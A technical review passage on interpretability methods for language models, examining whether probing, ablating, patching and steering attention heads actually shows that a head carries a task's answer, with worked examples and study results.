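Marking inactive heads is better than excluding them before the search. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked heads by how much ablating each one changed the probability of the correct token. Many of the top heads were sinks, especially early in training. The researchers discarded every head whose attention to the first token rose for all queries between two checkpoints. This makes sense for studying other attention patterns, but a filter based on attention alone can also remove heads that broadcast something the model needs.

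The label "inactive head" should also specify the inputs it applies to. Head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B is inactive on the Wikipedia text that Guo and colleagues tested, so a search limited to such text would provide no evidence for selecting it. But the model relies on the same head to predict code, so calling it inactive without that qualification would be wrong.

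## Whether changing a head proves that it carries the answer

In many head searches, a researcher uses a probe to find a head whose output separates correct answers from incorrect ones, then edits that output. When the model's answers change in the expected way, the researcher concludes that the head carries the answer.

The two results are not enough to support this conclusion. If the same kind of edit works equally well in other heads, its success does not distinguish this head from them. An edit can also push a head's output to values it never takes in normal use. In that case, the new answers show how later layers respond to an unusual input, which may have little to do with what the head normally contributes.

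### Probed heads and random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, compared heads selected by Inference-Time Intervention with heads chosen at random, which the original study of the method had not done. Using Alpaca-7B and TruthfulQA, they ranked the model's 1,024 heads by probe accuracy and took the best 16. They then drew 16 heads at random, repeated the draw 16 times, and steered every set along the difference of means at several strengths.

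Steering the probed heads gave much higher scores for truthfulness multiplied by informativeness than steering the random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

However, the test favours the heads chosen by the probe, because the steering direction comes from the same activations as the probe score. If a head's average output is nearly the same for true and false answers, the difference between the averages is mostly noise. Steering along that difference would have little effect, even if pushing the head in a better direction could strongly influence truthfulness. The comparison therefore shows which heads this method works on, but other heads may also be able to change the answers.

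To remove this dependence, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location. They used IPO (identity preference optimisation), a method for training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For a question $x$ with a true answer $y^+$ and a false one $y^-$, training minimises

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

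where $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the edited model and $\pi_0$ those of the original. The number $\tau$ sets how far the edit should shift the balance between the two answers. At $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5, which means multiplying the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 148. At $\tau = 0.5$ the target is 1, and the factor is only 2.7.

The edit itself is a small addition to what the heads in a layer write to the residual stream:

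$$(r_l \cdot a_l)\sum_{h \in S_l} W_O^{l,h}\, v_l^h$$

Here $a_l$ is the joined output of all the heads in layer $l$, and $S_l$ is the set of heads under test. The learned parameters are the vector $r_l$ and one vector $v_l^h$ for each head in $S_l$. The sum has the same form as the constant vector in Inference-Time Intervention, but the factor $r_l \cdot a_l$ is new and lets the strength of the edit vary with the input.

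Wang and Veitch first trained this kind of edit on all the heads, which gave an almost perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness. Restricting it to the 16 probed heads worked about as well. But the optimised edits were often just as effective in sets of 16 random heads, including the sets that had failed under the original method. Without that comparison, the result for the probed heads would have looked like excellent evidence that truthfulness is located in them.

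They then restricted the edit to a single head. For five of 24 randomly sampled heads, this worked as well as editing the whole model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would pass the same test, although with only 24 sampled, the number could be anywhere from about 70 to 430. The other 19 heads did not match the full edit, so the choice of head still makes some difference, but probe accuracy does not measure that difference.

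The single-head result is a little less striking than it sounds. As Wang and Veitch describe the method, the restriction applies only to the vectors $v_l^h$, which determine where the edit writes. The vector $r_l$ still reads from all 32 heads in the layer, so the strength of a "single-head" edit can depend on the other 31. A stricter version would limit $r_l$ to the same head or keep the strength constant.

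The probed heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, even when the edits were optimised. A model can score well by giving a true reference answer a higher probability than a false one, yet write neither because both are very unlikely. Wang and Veitch suggest that the probed heads might be special for what the model "knows" and not for what it says, but they do not consider their results rigorous evidence for this. A simpler explanation may be that the probes picked heads that respond to how the reference answers are written, since they were trained on the same kind of answers that the multiple-choice test uses.

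Random heads were also a necessary control in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about a grid of four images. The study forces a set of heads to attend to one image and measures how far the model's choice moves toward the matching option. Random heads could also steer the choice, so the study always compares a selected set's score with the scores of random sets.

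### Installing a behaviour or revealing one

A defender of probe searches can reply that Wang and Veitch trained their edits on 6,560 pairs of answers, so the edits could have taught the model a new behaviour instead of revealing where an existing one was. Fine-tuning can make a model write in rhyme, but that doesn't show that the weights it changed contained rhymes beforehand. On this view, the random heads were only convenient places to attach a trained component, and the success of editing them is not evidence against the probed heads.

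Wang and Veitch argue that a successful edit is not evidence of location, and this reply supports their argument. If training can install truthfulness through a random head, it can also install it through a probed head, so a successful edit to a probed head is no better proof that the head carries truthfulness. The reply is a good answer to the claim that random heads carry truthfulness, but Wang and Veitch do not make that claim.

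The structure of the network explains why editing so many different heads can make answers more truthful. Later layers receive only the sum of what the heads write, so a vector has the same effect on them whichever head in a given layer wrote it. Each head in Alpaca-7B can write along 128 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. If many directions lead later layers to produce more truthful answers, many heads will be able to write along at least one of them. Editing a head is therefore a more direct test of the layers after it than of the head itself.

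The first experiment still supports the claim that the probed heads carry the answer. Those heads did better than the others when pushed along directions taken from the model's own activations. Nothing was trained to change the output, so the result is harder to dismiss as a product of training. It is evidence that the natural difference between true and false answers in those heads points in a useful direction. But a head does not normally receive a constant push of many standard deviations, so even this experiment does not show how the unedited model chooses its answers.

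Comparing a learned edit with one that involves no learning can separate what the network does from what training the edit adds. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes copying in the whole state at a location from another run, and using the effect as the reference for any learned edit there. The paper applies this to distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in the model's state and copies only the part along that direction from one run to another. In published results, copying the learned part often changes the output more than copying the whole state does. For example, one direction for sentiment scored 109.8% on a scale where copying the whole state scores 100%.

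A calculation with two numbers shows how this can happen. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the states in the two runs, and let $w$ measure how strongly each number in the state affects the answer. Copying only the part along a direction $d$ of length 1 has the approximate effect

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

while copying the whole state has the effect $w \cdot \Delta$. Suppose $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. The whole state then has an effect of 1, but the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of about 1.21. The direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.21, so the two parts still add up to 1.

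The halfway direction does better because it changes the second number in the state, even though that number is the same in both runs. Copying the other part as well would change that number back. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, copying the whole state has no effect, because the output ignores the only number that differs between the runs, but copying along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5.

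Training that rewards a larger effect favors such directions. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in the model's last state to reverse the model's judgement of a film review. Copying the component along that direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Most of the excess disappeared when they used the same method but trained the direction to match the natural effect instead of exceeding it. In earlier layers, the learned directions had effects even where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

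The experiments concern the residual stream, but the calculation also applies to a head's output. A researcher who finds an effective direction in a head should therefore patch the head's whole output between a correct and an incorrect run. If that has no effect while the learned direction works well, training the direction probably created much of the effect. The exception is a head that carries two real signals that cancel each other, because patching part of its output can then do more than patching all of it. The calculation doesn't cover Wang and Veitch's optimised edits, which copy nothing between runs, but patching the five heads where those edits succeeded would show whether the heads normally influence truthfulness.

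### Patches that open a dormant pathway

The case with $w = (0, 1)$ is a simple version of a problem that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The problem arises from combining two kinds of direction. The activation along a disconnected direction differs between two prompts but has no effect on the output. The activation along a dormant direction could affect the output but is the same on both prompts. Patching either direction alone doesn't change the answer, but patching a direction halfway between them can, because the difference along the disconnected direction determines how far the patch moves the activation along the dormant one.

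Their example is a network that returns its input unchanged. For an input $x$, its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the input to the output, the first is disconnected, and the second is dormant. If we run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the same output as a run on 5 without changing the third unit, which normally carries the input.

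Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier work had shown that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 contributed very little. They trained one direction in the MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8 to carry the position signal, then patched each direction between prompts with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100%, the preference is gone, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average.

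| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one learned direction inside it removed almost half of the preference for that answer. Most of that effect depended on the disconnected part of the direction, which cannot influence the output by itself. Anyone who tested only the learned direction would have concluded that the MLP stores the order of the names.

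Makelov and colleagues accept the direction in the residual stream as a genuine representation of the signal, after further tests of how the model uses it. Patching this direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole state, so that result does not always mean that a location is wrong. The clearest warning sign in the MLP was that patching the whole component produced almost none of the intended effect.

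*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes the interpretation of this result as an "illusion". The original paper also points out a weakness of the three-unit example. If the hidden layer is described with different axes, the "illusory" direction becomes the faithful one, so the labels depend on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues answer that in a real model this change of axes would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. Their answer is reasonable if one already thinks of components as the natural units, which is also the assumption behind a search for heads.

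Head outputs are less prone to this problem than MLP activations. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden values, which its output matrix reduces to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. In LLaMA-7B, a head's output projection maps 128 values to 4,096, so it need not discard any information. Later layers may still not use some directions in the head's output, and a trained edit could combine one of these with a dormant direction.

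Makelov and colleagues also show that patching along a single direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one change to a weight matrix, which detects one direction in the input and adds another to the output. Researchers had already noticed that rank-one edits can change a fact even in layers that do not seem to store it. A dormant pathway would explain this. Wang and Veitch's edits are also rank-one changes, which may be partly why they succeed in so many places.

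### Four separate tests of a head

If a successful edit is weak evidence, combining it with other kinds of evidence might help. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined how far such a combination goes. The study used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. It applied four tests:

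1. Necessity: does setting the head's output to zero damage one type of question more than the others?
2. Decodability: can a simple classifier read information about the task from the head's output?
3. Same-prompt repair: after ablation, does restoring the head's original output on the same prompt undo the damage?
4. Cross-prompt transfer: does moving the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different calculation make the model perform the original one?

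The tests can disagree, as they do for Qwen2.5-7B's answers to questions about times, such as what time it is three hours before or after 2:00. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, which makes the answer about 6.5 times less probable. The largest drop on any other type of question was 0.486. The most important of the five is the first head in the first layer. Restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired 6%, so the head matters while the model reads the question.

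This makes it a promising candidate for a head that signals whether to add or subtract. Quirke moved its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. In a control where the source prompt asked for the same calculation as the target, the log-probability rose even more, by 1.338. The log-probabilities of other candidate answers also rose, including impossible ones. The patch had moved general information about the source prompt, and the choice of calculation did not explain the increase. Without the control, the first result would have looked like a successful transfer of "addition".

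Controlling for the answer is just as important. If two prompts have the same answer but require different calculations, a patch between them can make that answer more likely because the head carries the answer or something associated with it. Quirke therefore included patches from sources with matching answers as controls, along with random patches of the same size. A patch counted as a transfer only if it changed which answer the model ranked first and had a larger effect than the controls.

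None of the heads that passed the repair test at the prompt's tokens passed the transfer test. Some patches had almost no effect. In Llama, for instance, restoring one head repaired all the damage on digit questions, but moving its output to another prompt changed the source answer's log-probability by only 0.001. Other patches pushed the answer in the wrong direction or had no more effect than the controls.

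Some of these failures may have occurred simply because the head contained no information about the calculation, so there was nothing to transfer. The classifiers for Qwen's selected heads identified the type of question with 77% to 91% accuracy, but distinguishing questions about time from questions about digits is easier than distinguishing addition from subtraction. The paper gives no accuracy for distinguishing addition from subtraction in the Qwen head described above. In Llama, one head did distinguish the digit tasks with 92% accuracy, but it mattered when the model produced the answer, not when it read the prompt.

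The study has other limitations. Quirke ran the full transfer test on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions of each type, and did not calculate complete confidence intervals for the main results. The method did work in two other settings. A function vector raised Qwen's success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. In a tiny model trained on addition and subtraction, editing the residual stream made the model switch calculations 94% of the time, but only in one of three training runs. Neither result shows that the test would have detected a transferable calculation in a real attention head, and Quirke does not claim that such heads are absent.

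The same design would suit a search for factual answers. Suppose a head seems to carry "Canberra" at the end of "The capital of Australia is". A researcher could move its output into "The capital of Canada is" and see whether "Canberra" becomes more likely than "Ottawa". The control would use the head's output from "The largest city in Australia is". If the head carries the answer, only the output from the capital prompt should make "Canberra" more likely, whereas both outputs would if the head carries only "Australia", because the Canadian prompt still asks for a capital.

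### Correctness that researchers can read but not steer

If a readable signal guided the model's reasoning, strengthening it should lead to better answers. Nwadike and colleagues tested this in ChainSearch, their arithmetic game with backtracking. Probes there predicted the final outcome with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of a solution. One label for correctness was whether the final expression equals the target. The other was whether the current numbers can still reach the target without backtracking, which a computer can determine exactly at every step.

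The directions came from probes, differences of means, and direct optimisation, which trains a vector to make a correct final answer more likely. The first two kinds were more stable in attention heads than elsewhere in the model, staying similar within a head from one token of a calculation to the next. Heads therefore looked like the best place to steer.

Steering the heads had almost no benefit. The unsteered model solves about 71% of problems, so a test set of 256 should contain around 74 failures to correct. The best settings for heads corrected five, using either the difference-of-means direction, which also spoiled four correct answers, or direct optimisation, which spoiled three. Steering all 22 heads along the probe directions corrected three and spoiled seven. Choosing heads by how well they separated correct from incorrect cases gave no consistent advantage over choosing them at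 random.

Other settings did not help. The researchers reversed the directions, changed the strength, steered at different tokens, and moved the edit to the MLP layers and the residual stream. Repeated edits at several kinds of token changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. The edits altered the length of the solutions and how often the model backtracked, but they did not improve the reasoning. At least some of the comparisons between strengths used only 16 validation problems, which is too few to identify a setting with a small benefit, though a large benefit would probably have shown up.

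Direct optimisation failed here, whereas Wang and Veitch found that optimised edits worked in many places. The tasks differ in what an edit has to achieve. A model can become more truthful on TruthfulQA by avoiding popular misconceptions or changing its tone, and one general change may be enough for that. Reaching 425 from six numbers requires a particular series of calculations, and a fixed vector contains no information about which ones.

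COMPASS, which steers late heads toward the tokens that open correct replies, did improve mathematical answers with fixed vectors. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | COMPASS | ChainSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 4 to 12 billion parameters | 3 million parameters |
| Label | Whether the model's direct answer is correct | Whether the target is still reachable, or whether the final expression is correct |
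| Where researchers read the heads | Last token of the prompt | Many tokens throughout the solution |
| Output without steering | Usually a short answer | A complete search with backtracking |
| Result of steering | 14 to 39 points more on GSM8K | At most 5 of 256 answers corrected by steering heads, with 3 or more spoiled |

The most important difference is probably in what the models write without steering. The prompts in Dutta and colleagues' study discourage showing working, and the one for Qwen rules out any explanation, so part of the gain came from undoing a handicap the prompt had imposed. The ChainSearch model already writes out every step, and it has no better way of working that an edit could switch on.

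This would reconcile the results without assuming that correctness directions exist in large models and not in small ones. One test would be to use prompts that already ask for step-by-step reasoning. If COMPASS mainly makes the model start a derivation, its advantage should shrink with these prompts. A second test would be to train the small model on both short answers and full searches, then check whether steering can move it from one to the other. Size may still matter, since a model with 3 million parameters may lack abilities that steering could bring out in a larger one. The methods for choosing heads also differed, but in ChainSearch even steering every head did not help.

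A probe can predict failure without finding a cause. If an early signal reflects difficulty, shifting the model's state toward its state on an easy problem does not make the numbers easier to combine. A late signal may come from a mistake the model has already written, which steering cannot undo. Still, a failed edit doesn't prove that a location is irrelevant, because the edit may be too weak or point in the wrong direction, which may explain Phi-4's resistance to sign changes.

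### Steering without a readable answer

Conversely, steering can produce the right answer even when a standard tool cannot read it from the model's internal state. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors for 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or forming a plural, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average residual stream over 15 prompts with worked examples minus the average over 15 prompts without them. Nadaf then used the logit lens to test whether the correct answer ranked among the top ten tokens at any layer of an unsteered run.

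With a threshold of 10% accuracy for both measures, steering and decoding both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model. Steering succeeded where the logit lens failed in 10, and the reverse happened in only 3. The most dramatic factual example was naming capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Steering in layer 4 reached 88.0% accuracy, while the logit lens never exceeded 5.6%. (Another table in the paper gives 66.5% for steering on this task, which leaves the gap almost as wide.)

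Nadaf narrowed the gap with a stronger decoder, training small neural networks on the same activations. Each network was compared with a copy trained on shuffled labels, to check that it was not just learning which answers are common. Five of the ten combinations then became decodable, including capitals in Llama, where accuracy rose to 39.6%. The control was essential for questions about the colour of objects, where the networks reached more than 82% in every model. The copies with shuffled labels did about as well or better on these questions, because there are only a few common colours to guess from.

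The scoring may explain part of the remaining gap. Nadaf counted a steered reply as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in its first few tokens, but the logit lens had to find the answer's first token immediately. For capitals in Llama, the logit lens did best at the final layer, where it gives the model's actual ranking of next tokens. The unsteered model was therefore not about to name the capital, and there may have been no answer to decode. Even after steering, the logit lens reached at most 7.8% on this task. If that figure includes the final layer, the steered model must usually have written something else before the capital, or split the capital's name into tokens differently from how the test did. Scoring both measures over the same few tokens would show whether the difference in scoring contributes to the gap.

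The vectors themselves are stronger evidence that steering can work without supplying the answer. When Nadaf converted them into token scores, on average at most 3.5% of the 50 highest-ranked tokens were correct outputs for the task. For capitals, the vector must have caused the model to look up or express a name that came from elsewhere, much like the constant vector in Inference-Time Intervention.

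These vectors act on the residual stream, but steering a head could have the same effect. Suppose steering one head with the same vector each time makes a model answer "Canberra" for Australia, "Ottawa" for Canada and "Ankara" for Turkey. Steering that head would be an excellent way to control whether the model names capitals, so a search based on steering would rank the head highly. But the city names would still have to come from other parts of the model.
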